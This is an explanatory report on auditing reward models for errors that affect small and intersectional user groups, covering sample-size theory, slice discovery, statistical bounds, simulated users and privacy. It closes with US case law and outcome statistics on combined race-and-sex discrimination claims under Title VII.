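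The swap error is never smaller than the ordinary error, so a model with a low swap error passes both standards. But a model with a high swap error can still have a low ordinary error. In one of Okoroafor's examples, a model with 20 predicted values has a swap error of 0.25 and an ordinary error of 0.0125. Checking the swap error also takes more data, about md/ε² examples rather than (m + d)/ε². When m is 20, d is 100 and ε is 0.05, that is 800,000 examples rather than 48,000.

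An auditor can also train a second model to predict the reward model's losses. When a reward model predicts a 70% chance that people will prefer one answer in a pair, the average log loss implied by that prediction is 0.61. If people choose that answer only 40% of the time on some of these pairs, the actual average loss there is 0.87. Gollakota, Gopalan, Karan and colleagues (2025), in *When does a predictor know its own loss?*, prove that a second model that predicts losses better than the first model's own estimates reveals a failure of multicalibration, and that any such failure makes better loss prediction possible. Loss prediction is therefore no easier than auditing in the worst case, but it lets auditors use standard training tools.

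### One small group

Suppose a group makes up 0.2% of users, and an auditor wants to know whether a reward model's average predicted probability for the group is off by more than 10 percentage points. Estimating an average to within 0.1 takes about 1/0.1² = 100 judgments from different members of the group. If the auditor samples users at random, the number of examples needed is about

1 / (0.002 × 0.01) = 50,000

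The general theorem about training gives a very different number. A 10-point error within the group has a size-weighted value of 0.002 × 0.1 = 0.0002. If ε is 0.0002, 1/ε³ is about 10¹¹, roughly half a million times the number of comparisons in Community Alignment.

Both figures ignore constants. The 50,000 examples are for testing one named group's average on a finished model, while the 10¹¹ are enough to train a model that meets the tolerance at every predicted value for every group on a list. Nobody has shown that small groups require 10¹¹ examples. The theorem proves only that some combination of a population and a list of groups does, and the errors in the staircase population are spread over all its members rather than confined to 0.2% of them.

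Even the simpler formula 1/ε² would give 25 million examples, which is 500 times the auditor's 50,000. The figure is this high because the general analysis allows every example to add noise to a group's measured error, while only the one example in 500 that comes from this group does so. With 50,000 examples, the typical sampling error of the size-weighted gap is about √(0.002 / 50,000) = 0.0002, exactly the size the auditor needs to detect. A calculation that ignores the group's size gives √(1 / 50,000), or about 0.0045, which is 22 times as large. The other factor of 5,000 in the training figure is 1/ε, because the general method uses thousands of finely spaced predicted values, which a tolerance of 10 points within the group hardly requires.

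Theorems that take group size into account could close part of the gap. *A Unifying Perspective on Multicalibration* (2023) obtains guarantees that scale with the square root of a group's size. For a group that makes up 0.2% of the data, a general tolerance of 0.1 × √0.002, or about 0.0045, would then limit the group's own error to 10 points. If the 1/ε³ rate held for that kind of guarantee, the requirement would fall from about 10¹¹ to about 10⁷.

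Checking full calibration within the group also takes more than 50,000 random examples because, as *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) explains, the auditor has to certify every predicted value. With ten equally common bands of predictions, the auditor would need about 100 group members' judgments in each band, or 1,000 in total. Collecting them would take about 500,000 random examples, but only 1,000 if the auditor invited group members directly.

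### How to read worst-case results

A worst-case theorem shows that no method works well on every possible population, model and collection of groups, but a particular audit may still be easy. A computer can check all 738 groups in the audit by Rahul and colleagues almost instantly, so the hardness of agnostic learning doesn't matter there. The main constraint is the number of judgments from each group. Computation becomes the obstacle when the auditor searches a huge collection, such as every combination of 30 attributes or every group that a decision tree could define.

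The hardness results mainly limit what an auditor can conclude when a search finds nothing. If a search finds a group with a high error rate and new data from that group confirm it, the finding is valid even though the search method had no guarantee of finding such groups. But if the search finds nothing, the auditor can only say that this method found no such group. To rule out large errors, the auditor has to name the groups in advance and collect enough data from each, or use a collection of groups that can feasibly be searched in full.

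A developer shouldn't plan to collect 10¹¹ comparisons based on a data-requirement formula that omits constants, or assume that 8,000 are enough because ε = 0.05 sounds strict.

### Auditing a model that keeps changing

These calculations assume that the model stays the same, but a developer may replace a reward model before its audit is finished. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, note that a comprehensive audit can take several months. One earlier approach required the owner to keep the model's predictions unchanged on the cases the auditor had tested, which effectively prevented any meaningful update.

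Ajarra and Basu instead have the owner tell the auditor which models it might switch to. The auditor estimates the property being audited and identifies the candidates that would preserve it. The paper's main example is statistical parity, the difference between two groups' rates of positive decisions. If the current difference is 4 percentage points, the auditor looks for candidates with a difference close to that. The auditor can do this for any finite set of candidates, but Ajarra and Basu prove that for some infinite sets no auditor can reliably identify all the acceptable ones.

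Keeping one difference between two large groups unchanged does little to protect a small combined group. An update that changes the ranking on only 0.5% of pairs could reverse every ranking for a group with 0.2% of the pairs. So an auditor who approved the old model can't rely on the developer's assurance that the new one behaves almost identically on average.

Retesting a reward model can take fairly little extra work, however, because people's recorded choices don't depend on the model. The auditor can run each new version on the same stored pairs. *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (2026) recommends learning groups of similar cases from separate data and fixing them before anyone looks at the audit outcomes, so that auditors can compare several models on the same groups. This method can miss errors unrelated to the outcome used to form the groups.

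Testing both models on the same pairs also makes changes easier to detect. Suppose the old model ranks 25 of 100 independent pairs from a group incorrectly and the new one 33. If each model was tested on a separate sample of 100, that difference could easily be due to chance. If both were tested on the same 100 pairs, they might disagree on only ten, with the new model wrong on nine of those. A split at least this uneven would occur only about 2% of the time if the models were equally accurate.

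The developer must not train on the stored pairs or use them to choose between versions, because the new reward model could then do well on those pairs without serving the group any better. The pairs also become outdated when the language model changes. If it starts writing shorter answers or new kinds of refusals, the reward model will be scoring text unlike the text in the stored pairs, and the auditor will need new judgments from members of the group.

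## Finding affected groups that nobody listed in advance

The tests described so far check groups that an auditor has already named. But a reward model might work poorly for retired nurses who write in a second language, and a list built from age, sex and ethnicity would not include that group. To find it, the auditor has to search the model's mistakes for a pattern, then collect separate evidence that the pattern is real.

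### Grouping mistakes that resemble each other

Slice discovery automatically searches for sets of examples, known as slices, on which a model does unusually badly. Early methods searched recorded labels, and *BehaviorBox* (2025) points out that this works only if somebody has recorded the right ones. Newer methods often convert each example into numbers that represent its content, then look for clusters. *CB-SLICE* (2026), a method for image classifiers, clusters only the misclassified examples, so that correct ones don't obscure the pattern of errors.

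*Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) adds a human annotator, who labels whether each example belongs to a suspected slice. The program uses each answer to choose the next example, and it learned fastest when it chose the examples it classified with the least confidence. In tests on online comments with toxicity labels, it reached competitive accuracy on several slices with 2% to 10% of the available membership labels. For comments with the reader reaction "disagree", it was 85.8% accurate after 250 of 12,504 labels. In a comparison using a simpler classifier, identity slices such as "female" and "christian" needed only a few hundred labels, while accuracy on "disagree" and "sad" improved little with fewer than 1,000. The researchers suggest that slices whose members share similar words are easier to identify.

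These figures measure how well the program recognizes slices that people had already defined. They don't show that it can find an unknown slice, or that the toxicity classifier makes more mistakes in the slices the program learned. Accuracy is also a poor measure for rare groups, because if a group makes up 2% of the examples, a program that always answers "no" is 98% accurate.

Slice discovery can reveal an error tied to who the user is only if the error shows in the text or the auditor adds the user's recorded attributes to each example. For example, an annotator can see that a prompt concerns widows' pensions, but not that a woman over 65 judged the answers. Automated searches of preference data have mostly found properties of answers. *UNMASK* (2026) found length, formatting and apologetic refusals, and *RewardExplainer* (2026) found that reward models favor plain, direct answers and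 friendly framing.

An auditor can also look for people, rather than texts, with unusually many reward model errors. Take the earlier example, in which the model's error rate is 45% for 2% of users and 25% for everyone else, and suppose that 1,400 people each judge 20 pairs. If errors are independent, the model will make nine or more errors for about 59% of the affected people and 4% of the others. About 72 people will meet that threshold, and 16 of them (23%) will be from the affected group. The auditor can interview these 72 people about what they have in common, including attributes that nobody recorded. Strong personal tastes would add more unaffected people to the list, so the interviews can only suggest a group.

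### Making a reward model expose its own mistakes

Searching existing data can't find errors on answers that the data don't contain. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, use the reward model to generate such answers. They start with a language model trained to write preferred answers. At each step, they choose a token that the reward model scores low from the language model's most likely next tokens, while keeping the text fluent. This should produce good answers with low scores. To get bad answers with high scores, they train a second language model on reversed preferences and choose high-scoring tokens instead.

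A generated answer counts as a failure if the reward model ranks it in the wrong order, for example by scoring a good answer below the one the original annotator rejected. Two other language models, Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4, checked whether the good answers were still good and the bad ones still bad. On two safety datasets, the method found misjudged good answers more effectively than random edits or a language model prompted with relevant attributes, and it found misjudged bad answers about as well as they did. Retraining on the failures made the reward model more robust, on average, to padding, repetition, capital letters and misspellings.

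This method can't detect when a reward model misjudges a particular group's preferences, because it uses no information about users. Its standard for a good answer comes from everyone's pooled choices. If most people prefer direct answers but women over 65 prefer cautious ones, a high score for a direct answer will look correct even when the user is one of those women. The auditor could start from a language model trained only on older women's choices, but that would require having already identified the group and collected its data.

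### Crossing personal attributes with circumstances

Some errors affect a group only in certain circumstances. In *CIFA*, Aslam, Alsayed and colleagues (2026) audited programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. They crossed race and age with lighting, image quality and accessories such as glasses, then ranked every combination above a minimum size by accuracy. On one dataset, a program was right for 92.34% of all images but only 65.91% of those in the worst combination.

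That combination is probably small, since 65.91% matches 29 correct answers out of 44. Even so, if the true accuracy were 92.34%, a result this bad would occur by chance less than once in a million, so searching several hundred combinations can't explain it. The 65.91% may still be too low, because the researchers picked the worst result and didn't check it on new images. They report the worst lighting or quality group (86.59%) but not the worst race or age group, so it is unclear how much of the problem appears only when attributes are combined.

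This approach is the easiest of the three to adapt to errors tied to who the user is. An auditor could cross annotators' age and sex with the topic of the prompt or the length of the answers, and might find that the reward model fails older women only on medical questions. The demographic labels in *CIFA* describe the person in the picture, so the auditor would have to replace them with labels for the people who judge the answers. The search also can't find a group defined by an attribute that nobody recorded.

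### Why the same data can't confirm a suspicion

The worst of many small groups can appear to have a high error rate by chance alone, and new data from it will usually look better. If an auditor tests 40 independent pairs from each of 100 groups, and the true error rate is 25% in every group, the worst group will typically show about 17 errors. Another 40 pairs from that group would show ten on average. Because the auditor picked the group for its high error count, the first result overstates its true error rate.

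Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) deal with this in *Measurement Under Selection* by splitting the data in half. In the first half, used for discovery, they compare error rates for examples with and without each candidate property. They also shuffle the property labels at random to see how large a difference chance can produce. They then test the properties that pass this screen on the second half, where the difference must have the same direction and be at least 10 percentage points. In a test on 160 artificial questions, the three largest differences fell from 67, 55 and 44 points in the discovery half to 48, 42 and 34 in the second.

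The drawback is a high chance of missing real errors. Simulations with 115 to 160 examples confirmed a true 15-point difference only 4% to 10% of the time. The difference had to be 36 to 47 points to be confirmed 80% of the time. The simulated property applied to half of all examples, so a difference would be much harder to confirm in a combined group that makes up 2% of them.

A large error can still be confirmed after splitting the data, because the auditor tests only a few groups in the second half. PRISM should contain about 28 people from the 2% group in the earlier example, or 14 in each half. With the same assumptions as before, confirming a 45% error rate takes about six people if the auditor tests one group and nine if the auditor tests five, compared with 17 for a correction that covers 738 groups. All of a person's pairs have to go into the same half, because otherwise one person's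 unusual tastes could both suggest the pattern and confirm it.

### Bounds that hold for every group at once

Splitting the data is unnecessary if the auditor fixes a collection of groups in advance and calculates bounds that hold for all of them together. The bound for the worst group then remains valid even though the auditor picked that group after seeing the results. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, by John Cherian and Emmanuel Candès, does this with the bootstrap. The auditor draws a new sample of the same size from the data, with replacement, and recalculates every group's result. Repeating this hundreds of times, and recording the largest deviation from the original results each time, shows how far off the least accurate estimate is likely to be.

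The results of tiny groups fluctuate so much that they would dominate these maxima and make the bounds useless for every group. Cherian and Candès therefore rescale each deviation by the size of the group. Above a chosen minimum share, 1% in their experiments, a group's margin of error varies with its size as an ordinary standard error does. Below the minimum, the margin grows much faster as groups get smaller. A group with a 0.2% share gets a margin 25 times as wide as a group with 1%, whereas its standard error would be only 2.2 times as large. The method can cover infinitely many groups, such as all age ranges, but its margins for the smallest ones are too wide to be informative.

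The guarantee is exact only for large samples. In simulations that aimed for 90%, all the bounds held simultaneously in 81% to 87% of trials with 200 cases and in 88% to 91% with 1,600. The method also assumes independent cases, but preference pairs from the same person may be related. The auditor should therefore resample people, keeping each person's pairs together, instead of resampling single pairs.

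Cherian and Candès set a stricter standard for certifying that a group is well served than for flagging it as badly served, because they consider a false certificate more harmful than a false flag. They limit the chance of issuing even one false certificate, but for flags they limit only the expected share that are false. They applied the flagging method to COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, using records of 6,781 people. The method flagged nearly every group of people under 25 as having a false alarm rate at least 5 percentage points above average. For flagging groups from an infinite collection, Cherian and Candès recommend splitting the data, for example by using a decision tree to find candidate groups in one part and testing them on the other.

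Tang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing*, avoid resampling. Their method asks how unevenly the auditor would have to weight the observed cases to make the gaps between groups disappear. If only very uneven weights would do it, the gaps are probably real. A faster variant measures unevenness by squared distance, which gives a direct formula. The researchers compared both with the bootstrap in simulations that aimed for 95%:

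| | Bootstrap | Empirical likelihood | Faster variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials in which the region contained the true values | 89–93% | 94–95% | 91–95% |
| Minutes to run the simulation (4,000 cases, ten groups) | 50.4 | 28.3 | 0.04 |

The comparison covers only two to ten groups that don't overlap, each with at least 200 cases, and uses the bootstrap without rescaling. Groups defined by combined attributes do overlap, and the joint test fails if the list includes women, women under 65 and women over 65, because the first group is made up of the other two. The auditor would have to remove such redundant groups.

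Tang and colleagues certify a model as fair whenever they find no significant difference, which is weak evidence of fairness for small groups. Cherian and Candès certify a model only when the data show that the disparity is within a stated tolerance, which is much safer for such groups.

### Recruiting people from the suspected group

The most direct way to confirm that a group is affected is to ask new members of it to judge new pairs. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) invited PRISM's participants back after two years, and 530 took part, for an average of 52 minutes at £12 an hour. The cost per person was almost the same as in the original study, so wages for the 66 people in the earlier worked audit would still be about £700. Finding those people would cost more, even if screening each candidate took only 30 seconds and so cost 10p at the same hourly rate. If the group makes up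 0.2% of the people screened, the auditor has to screen about 500 people to find one member, so finding 66 would cost about £3,300.

Inviting former participants avoids the screening, because their attributes are already on record. But only about 38% of PRISM's participants returned, and at that rate about 11 of the 28 people in the 2% group would return. Their new judgments would also test only whether their earlier choices were typical of them. If the search found the group because a few of its members had unusual tastes, asking the same people again would repeat the mistake.

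Even newly recruited participants can't show why the reward model fails their group. Older women, for example, might disagree with the model because of their age and sex, or because more of them live alone. The participants' answers also can't represent the views of people who refuse to take part.

### Texts that differ only in who is asking

An auditor can test combinations of attributes without recruiting people by using matched prompts. For example, the auditor writes four versions of a prompt about saving for retirement, which state that the user is 70, a woman, both or neither. The reward model then scores the same two answers, one direct and one cautious, for each version. Rahul and colleagues used the same design with fictional Indian people. Suppose the direct answer scores 1.0 higher than the cautious one when the prompt states neither attribute, 0.9 higher with either attribute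 alone and 0.2 higher with both. Adding the separate effects predicts a difference of 0.8 with both, so the interaction is −0.6. Testing 1,000 prompts this way, each with four versions and two answers, takes 8,000 scores, which require little computation.

The test shows how stating an identity changes the reward model's scores, but not whether the change is correct. If older women prefer cautious answers, scoring those answers higher for them is an improvement, and a reward model that ignores the added sentence serves them worse. Most users also don't state their age and sex, and the reward model may react differently to indirect clues such as wording or topic.

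### Simulated users

A language model can play a thousand members of a rare group for little more than the cost of running it, but it may not reproduce their individual preferences. Kirk and colleagues repeated their experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant, using the person's demographic details and self-described values. The simulation reproduced the overall popularity of four chatbots almost perfectly, with correlations of 0.98 to 0.99, but was much worse at individual preferences. GPT-4o picked the person's favorite 40% of the time when it read the real conversations and 32% when it held the conversations itself. Chance would give 25%, and people's own ratings and rankings agreed on a favorite 69% of the time. The simulated users who held their own conversations also ranked the first chatbot in the list best in 45% of trials and the last one best in only 7%.

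Combined groups are even harder. Rennard and Xypolopoulos found in survey data that when language models simulate people with two attributes, they tend to answer as if the person had only one. The attribute they keep has little to do with which one matters more to real people, and they drop race and religion too often. Telling the models to reason step by step or to integrate both identities didn't help. GPT-5.5, one of the two newest models tested, made errors about a third smaller than GPT-4o-mini's but dropped one of the attributes just as often.

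For groups with two attributes, adding up the real shifts for each attribute alone predicted answers much better than simulating respondents with GPT-4o-mini. About 24% of the simulated respondents would have had to change their answers to match the real group, compared with 6% for the additive prediction. An auditor with data on women and on people over 65 should therefore trust the additive prediction over simulated women over 65, although neither method can reveal an interaction between the two attributes.

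More detailed descriptions may make matters worse. In *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026) found that simulated people became more alike inside the model as the descriptions grew richer. They also tested whether groups that disagree in reality still disagree when simulated, and found weak or negative correlations, including −0.37 for GPT-4o's judgments of how appealing websites are. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) found the opposite distortion in a marketing task, where models made gaps between groups two to four times too large. Both results could hold if models exaggerate the effect of one familiar attribute and neglect the rest.

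None of these studies tested how closely simulated users' choices between chatbot answers match those of real people in a combined group. *PRISM-X* comes closest, but it reports results for individuals and for everyone together. Simulated users may help an auditor try out a questionnaire or find groups to investigate, but they can't confirm that a real group is badly served.

### Privacy and missing attributes

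The members of a real group small enough to need special recruitment are also easy to identify. Suppose an audit reports that a reward model was wrong on 12 of 40 pairs about religion from eight women over 65, and on 7 of 35 pairs from the seven who aren't disabled. By subtraction, it was wrong on all five pairs from the disabled woman. Anyone who knows who she is and can run the model on those pairs can work out which response she preferred in each.

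Differential privacy protects participants by adding enough random noise that the results would look nearly the same whether or not any one person took part. At a common setting (ε = 1), if each person judges 20 pairs, the noise in the number of errors has a standard deviation of about 28. That is about 0.2 percentage points of the error rate for 800 people judging 16,000 pairs, but about 18 percentage points for eight people judging 160 pairs, which hides most errors an auditor might look for. The auditor could instead share exact figures for small groups confidentially, with only the developer or a regulator.

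Many developers don't know their users' attributes and have to guess them. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) found that using inferred race makes disparities look smaller, even when most of the guesses are right. The problem grows with each attribute added. If 80% of guesses are right for each of two attributes and the mistakes are independent, only 64% of the people assigned to the combined group belong there. If the reward model's true error rate is 45% for that group and 25% for everyone else, the measured rate for the group would be about 38%. *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups* (2025) studies what an auditor can guarantee knowing only the error rate of the model that guesses the attribute. That guarantee may be weak for rare groups, because a model that is wrong about only 1% of people can miss every member of a group that makes up 0.2%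 of the population.

An auditor can also combine separate datasets that each record some of the attributes. *Beyond Internal Data* (2025) calculates every joint distribution that fits such data, which gives bounds instead of a single estimate. In the 20%/10% example, however, the averages for A and B and the size of the combined group allow any error rate from 0% to 100% for people with both attributes.

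People seem to prefer being asked directly. Participants in *PRISM-X* rated the acceptability of personalizing a chatbot at 74 out of 100 when it used what users chose to tell it, and 53 when it used what the system inferred about them. But if the people the model serves worst are more likely to decline to answer, the error rate among those who do answer will be too low, and recruiting more people in the same way won't correct it.

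## How courts have treated claims that combine two categories

An auditor who suspects that a model fails a combined group can add that group to the list of groups to test. In employment law, a statute sets the list, and judges have had to decide whether one claim can combine two categories. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main US law against discrimination at work, forbids employers to disadvantage anyone because of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. In 1976, a federal court in Missouri ruled that Black women could not sue as a combined group. Mayeri writes in *Intersectionality and Title VII* that most courts had stopped rejecting such claims out of hand by the mid-1990s, but people who allege several kinds of discrimination still seem to win less often than other plaintiffs.

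### DeGraffenreid v. General Motors

Before 1970, General Motors employed only one Black woman at its assembly plant in St. Louis, as a janitor. It kept all women off the assembly line until May 1970. The company said that Missouri limited women to a nine-hour day and that sending them home early could disrupt production. Some women worked in the department that made seats and upholstery, but none were Black. In January 1974, during a recession, the company laid off workers in reverse order of hiring, as its union agreement required, and every Black woman hired after 1970 lost her job.

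Five of them sued, arguing that the layoffs continued the effects of the company's earlier refusal to hire Black women. Without that refusal, they said, they would have applied between 1965 and 1967 and had several more years of seniority.

The trial judge at first declined to decide the case without a trial. In May 1976 he reconsidered on his own initiative and ruled for General Motors (Wangelin, 1976, *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., Etc*). He found that the seniority system did not carry forward past sex discrimination, because the company had hired women for years before the Act. He also dismissed the race claim and recommended joining it to another race case against General Motors. The women objected that theirs was not purely a race claim. Crenshaw (1989) points out in *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex* that the plaintiffs in the other case later won in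 part, but that the court there did not consider the seniority system.

Wangelin's reasoning has four steps:

1. Title VII lists separate categories, and neither earlier decisions nor the legislative history treats Black women as a protected class.
2. The women must therefore prove race discrimination or sex discrimination, "but not a combination of both".
3. Combining the two would create a new class with a "super-remedy" and greater standing than, for example, Black men.
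4. Once courts accept one new class, "the mathematical principles of permutation and combination" will produce others without limit.

The women appealed to the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Missouri, which upheld the dismissal of their Title VII claims in 1977 for a different reason. The Supreme Court had just ruled in a case against the Teamsters union that an ordinary seniority system is lawful even if it perpetuates the effects of discrimination from before the Act. The Eighth Circuit applied that rule and held that complaints about later hiring came too late. It said that it did not fully agree with Wangelin's reasoning, and it sent the race claim back for reconsideration.

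*Lam's Legacy*, a law review article about a later case, describes the Eighth Circuit as affirming that Black women are not a special class. That overstates what the appeals court endorsed. The five women would have lost their seniority claim even if the judges had accepted that Black women can be a protected group.

### Objections to each step

The wording of Title VII allows judges to consider categories in combination. In Jefferies v. Harris County Community Action Association (1980), the Fifth Circuit held that the word "or" in the statute's list of protected characteristics shows that Congress meant to prohibit discrimination based on "any or all" of them.

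The legislative history also contains more on this question than Wangelin thought. Mayeri describes a memorandum that the civil rights lawyer Pauli Murray circulated to members of Congress and the Johnson administration in April 1964, when the Senate seemed likely to drop sex from the bill. Murray argued that a Black woman can seldom tell whether an employer is discriminating against her because of her race or her sex, so a law that covered only race would fail to protect her. The memorandum shows that Murray raised the issue with lawmakers before they voted, though it doesn't prove that Congress intended to protect combinations.

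Crenshaw's main objection is to testing each category alone. If an employer can answer a sex claim by pointing to the white women it hired, and a race claim by pointing to Black men, then white women's experience defines sex discrimination and Black men's experience defines race discrimination. Black women are protected only as far as their experience matches that of one of these groups. The General Motors plant closely resembled the gerrymandering example of Kearns and colleagues, in which a classifier accepts white women and Black men but rejects Black women.

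The remedy the women sought also doesn't seem "super." They wanted the seniority they would have had if the company had hired them earlier, and a successful Black man or white woman would have asked for the same thing. Crenshaw adds that white men who allege reverse discrimination are also making a combined claim. If they had to prove race and sex discrimination separately, the employer could defeat the race claim by showing that it treated white women well, and the sex claim by showing that it treated Black men well. Yet Crenshaw found no case in which a court had turned white men away for this reason. She concludes that judges see Black women as a combination because they differ from white men in two ways, but don't see white men as one.

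The remaining concern is that the combinations could be endless. Title VII's five categories can form 26 combinations of two or more, and far more actual groups, because each category has many values. But a court hears one claim at a time, and each plaintiff still has to prove that the employer discriminated, so allowing Black women to sue doesn't mean that plaintiffs from other combined groups will win. The number of groups is a bigger problem for an auditor, because testing hundreds at once will flag some by chance.

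### Too different to represent others, too few to count

Crenshaw also discusses cases in which judges made the opposite mistake. In Moore v. Hughes Helicopters (1983), a Black woman alleged discrimination in promotions. Between 1976 and 1979, Black women held at most 2.2% of first-level supervisory jobs at the company and none of the jobs in the top five labor grades. White women held few more, at most 3.3% and 1.4%. Even so, the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, agreed that Moore could not represent all women, because she had complained of discrimination only as a Black woman.

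That ruling prevented Moore from using the figures for all women or for all Black employees. The judges then counted only Black women who were qualified for the jobs, and said she had not shown there were any. They added that promoting only two Black women to supervisor would have produced the expected number, so the shortfall did not prove discrimination.

In Payne v. Travenol, two Black women sued a pharmaceutical plant on behalf of all its Black workers. The court narrowed the case to Black women, reasoning that their interests might conflict with those of Black men. It then let the women rely on statistics about race in general and found extensive race discrimination. Black men got no remedy, even though the evidence covered them.

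Crenshaw faults one court for treating Black women as the same as white women and another for treating them as different, and she anticipates the complaint that this is inconsistent. She answers by comparing discrimination to traffic at an intersection, where a person can be hit by cars from one road, the other, or both. Black women may experience the discrimination that white women experience, the discrimination that Black men experience, the two added together, or discrimination aimed at Black women in particular. The third corresponds roughly to an additive effect and the fourth to an interaction. Kanubala and Valera's definition of intersectional discrimination, which they trace to Crenshaw, covers only the fourth, so it is narrower than her account.

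Auditors face the same choice when they decide how far to pool data. Wangelin treated the record for white women as evidence about Black women, which hid Black women's exclusion. The judges in Moore refused to consider anyone else's record, which left too little evidence to show anything. Kotkin (2009), in *Diversity and Discrimination*, proposes something closer to partial pooling, in which courts look more widely for relevant comparisons, statistics and anecdotes when a plaintiff's identity is more specific. This carries the same risk as pooling toward larger groups, because evidence that white women and Black men were treated well can make a Black woman's valid claim look weak.

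### Sex plus another attribute

The Supreme Court had rejected a version of Wangelin's second step five years before he relied on it. In Phillips v. Martin Marietta (1971), an employer refused to consider women with preschool-age children for a trainee job but accepted men with children of the same age. Women made up 70% to 75% of the applicants and 75% to 80% of the people hired, so the Fifth Circuit saw no discrimination against women. Despite the high share of women hired, the Supreme Court held that an employer can't have one hiring policy for mothers and another for fathers unless being a woman without young children is a genuine requirement of the job. It sent the case back for evidence on that point.

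Lawyers call this a "sex-plus" claim. Kotkin traces the term to a dissenting judge in the lower court, who used it to attack the employer's argument that discrimination based on sex plus something else is lawful. Jefferies extended the idea to race. A Black woman had lost a promotion to a Black man, and the Fifth Circuit held that an employer's fair treatment of Black men and of white women does not rule out discrimination against Black women. If Title VII protects women with young children, even though it doesn't mention having children, it would be odd if it didn't protect women of a particular race. The Tenth Circuit quoted the Fifth Circuit's reading of "or" with approval in Hicks v. Gates Rubber (1987).

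*Lam's Legacy* objects that a sex-plus claim treats race as a secondary trait that picks out a subset of women. The label can also mislead a court about whom to compare the plaintiff with. If sex comes first, the court may look for men who were treated better than she was and pay little attention to white women who were also treated better.

In Judge v. Marsh (1986), a federal trial court in Washington accepted combined claims but allowed only one added attribute, because it worried that unlimited combinations would turn the law into a "many-headed Hydra". Under this limit, the five categories in Title VII produce ten pairs instead of 26 combinations of two or more. The rule is easy to apply, but nothing in the statute's wording suggests it, and it would exclude a woman whose employer disadvantaged her only because of the combination of being Black, female and Muslim. Similarly, an auditor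 who checks only pairs of attributes keeps the list short but can miss an error that appears only when three attributes combine.

Lam v. University of Hawaii (1994) came closest to Crenshaw's position. Maivân Clech Lâm, a Vietnamese woman, applied to direct a program in Pacific-Asian law at the university's law school. She made a shortlist of ten, but a new chair of the appointments committee opposed her, and the school canceled the search. It canceled a second search after a white woman declined the job. Lâm presented evidence that the chair had difficulty dealing with women and that a professor had said the director should not be a woman. The trial court ruled against her without a trial because the committee had looked favorably on an Asian man and a white woman.

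The Ninth Circuit overturned that ruling. Citing Crenshaw, it criticized the lower court for giving racism and sexism "almost mathematical treatment", as if discrimination against Asian women were the sum of discrimination against Asian men and against white women. The decision required a court to hear the evidence about Asian women specifically, but it did not establish that the university had discriminated.

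Age raises a further difficulty because a separate statute covers it. In Frappied v. Affinity Black Hawk (2020), women over 40 who had lost their jobs at a Colorado casino sued for discrimination based on sex and age together. The Tenth Circuit held that Title VII allows such claims, and that an older woman should be compared with older men. It revived the claim that the layoffs had fallen more heavily on older women, but upheld the dismissal of the Title VII claim that the casino had intentionally singled them out.

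The size of a disparity can depend heavily on which groups are compared. Suppose a company lays off 30% of its older women and 10% of everyone else, and a fifth of each sex is over 40. The layoff rate is then 14% for all women and 10% for all men, but 30% for older women and 10% for older men. The plaintiffs don't have to prove that sex and age interact, because older women would still fare worse than older men if the two effects simply added up.

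In 2006 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, also told its staff that an employer can break the law by discriminating against African American women even if it treats white women and African American men fairly. In 2024 California amended its civil rights laws to cover discrimination based on combinations of characteristics. *Lam's Legacy* notes that the Supreme Court has never directly ruled on whether Title VII covers these combinations. The answer therefore still depends on decisions of the regional appeals courts.

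### How often these claims succeed

Kotkin collected 26 decisions by federal trial courts in and around New York City between June 2006 and June 2007. In each case, the employee had alleged discrimination by race and sex or by age and sex, and the employer had asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. Employers won on every claim in 22 cases, won on all but one claim in three, and lost entirely in one. Kotkin reports this as a 96% success rate for employers, compared with the Federal Judicial Center's figure of 73% for employment discrimination cases in general.

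Both percentages count partial victories, and an employer who faces two claims has two chances of a partial victory. If judges dismissed each claim 73% of the time, independently of the other, they would dismiss at least one of two claims in 1 − 0.27² = 93% of cases. Most of the gap between 73% and 96% could therefore arise even if adding a second claim did not weaken the first.

The complete victories are better evidence. Employers won completely in 22 of Kotkin's 26 cases (85%). Their general rate of complete victories is at most 73%, because that figure also counts partial victories. But the sample is small. If the true rate were 73%, chance alone would produce at least that many complete victories in 26 cases about 13% of the time.

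A worker who says "it was my race or my sex, I don't know which" is making two alternative claims, while the women in DeGraffenreid made a single combined one. Kotkin says that most judges analyze the race evidence and then the sex evidence without considering a combination. Kotkin's 96% comes mostly from decisions that don't discuss combinations, so *Lam's Legacy* is wrong to cite it as the share of cases lost by workers who allege intersectional discrimination. The 73% covers all employment discrimination cases in which the employer asked for summary judgment, including those with several claims, but *Lam's Legacy* cites it as the share lost by workers who allege a single kind of discrimination.

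In Harrington v. Cleburne County Board of Education (2000), an Alabama judge ordered a Black woman who alleged unequal pay to drop all but one of her claims, present them as a combined claim, or argue them in separate trials. The appeals court struck down parts of the order but let him make her choose between a combined claim and separate trials. According to Kotkin, no later decision had cited the case by 2009.

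Rachel Kahn Best and colleagues (2011) reached a similar result to Kotkin's in a larger study, using a sample of federal employment discrimination opinions spanning 35 years. They found, as Mayeri quotes them, that plaintiffs who alleged discrimination on more than one ground were "only half as likely to win their cases" as others. They also found that women of color were less likely to win than any other demographic group. This is a separate result, since a woman of color may bring a claim based on race alone.

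Neither study can show that judges treat equally strong cases differently, because cases don't reach a written decision at random. Suppose judges apply the same standard to every case, and plaintiffs win 50% of strong cases and 10% of weak ones. If half the cases with one claim are strong, plaintiffs win 30% of them. If only one in eight cases with several claims is strong, plaintiffs win 15% of those, half the rate for single claims, even though the judges aren't biased against combined claims.

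There are reasons to expect such a difference. Most workers file their first complaint with the EEOC without a lawyer, using a form that invites them to check a box for every category that might apply. Someone who knows little about why she was passed over may check race, sex and age, and a lawyer may keep all three to avoid losing one on a technicality. A worker with clear evidence, such as a manager's remark about older employees, has less need to add other categories. The number of claims per 100 complaints rose from 113 in 1993 to 123 in 2006.

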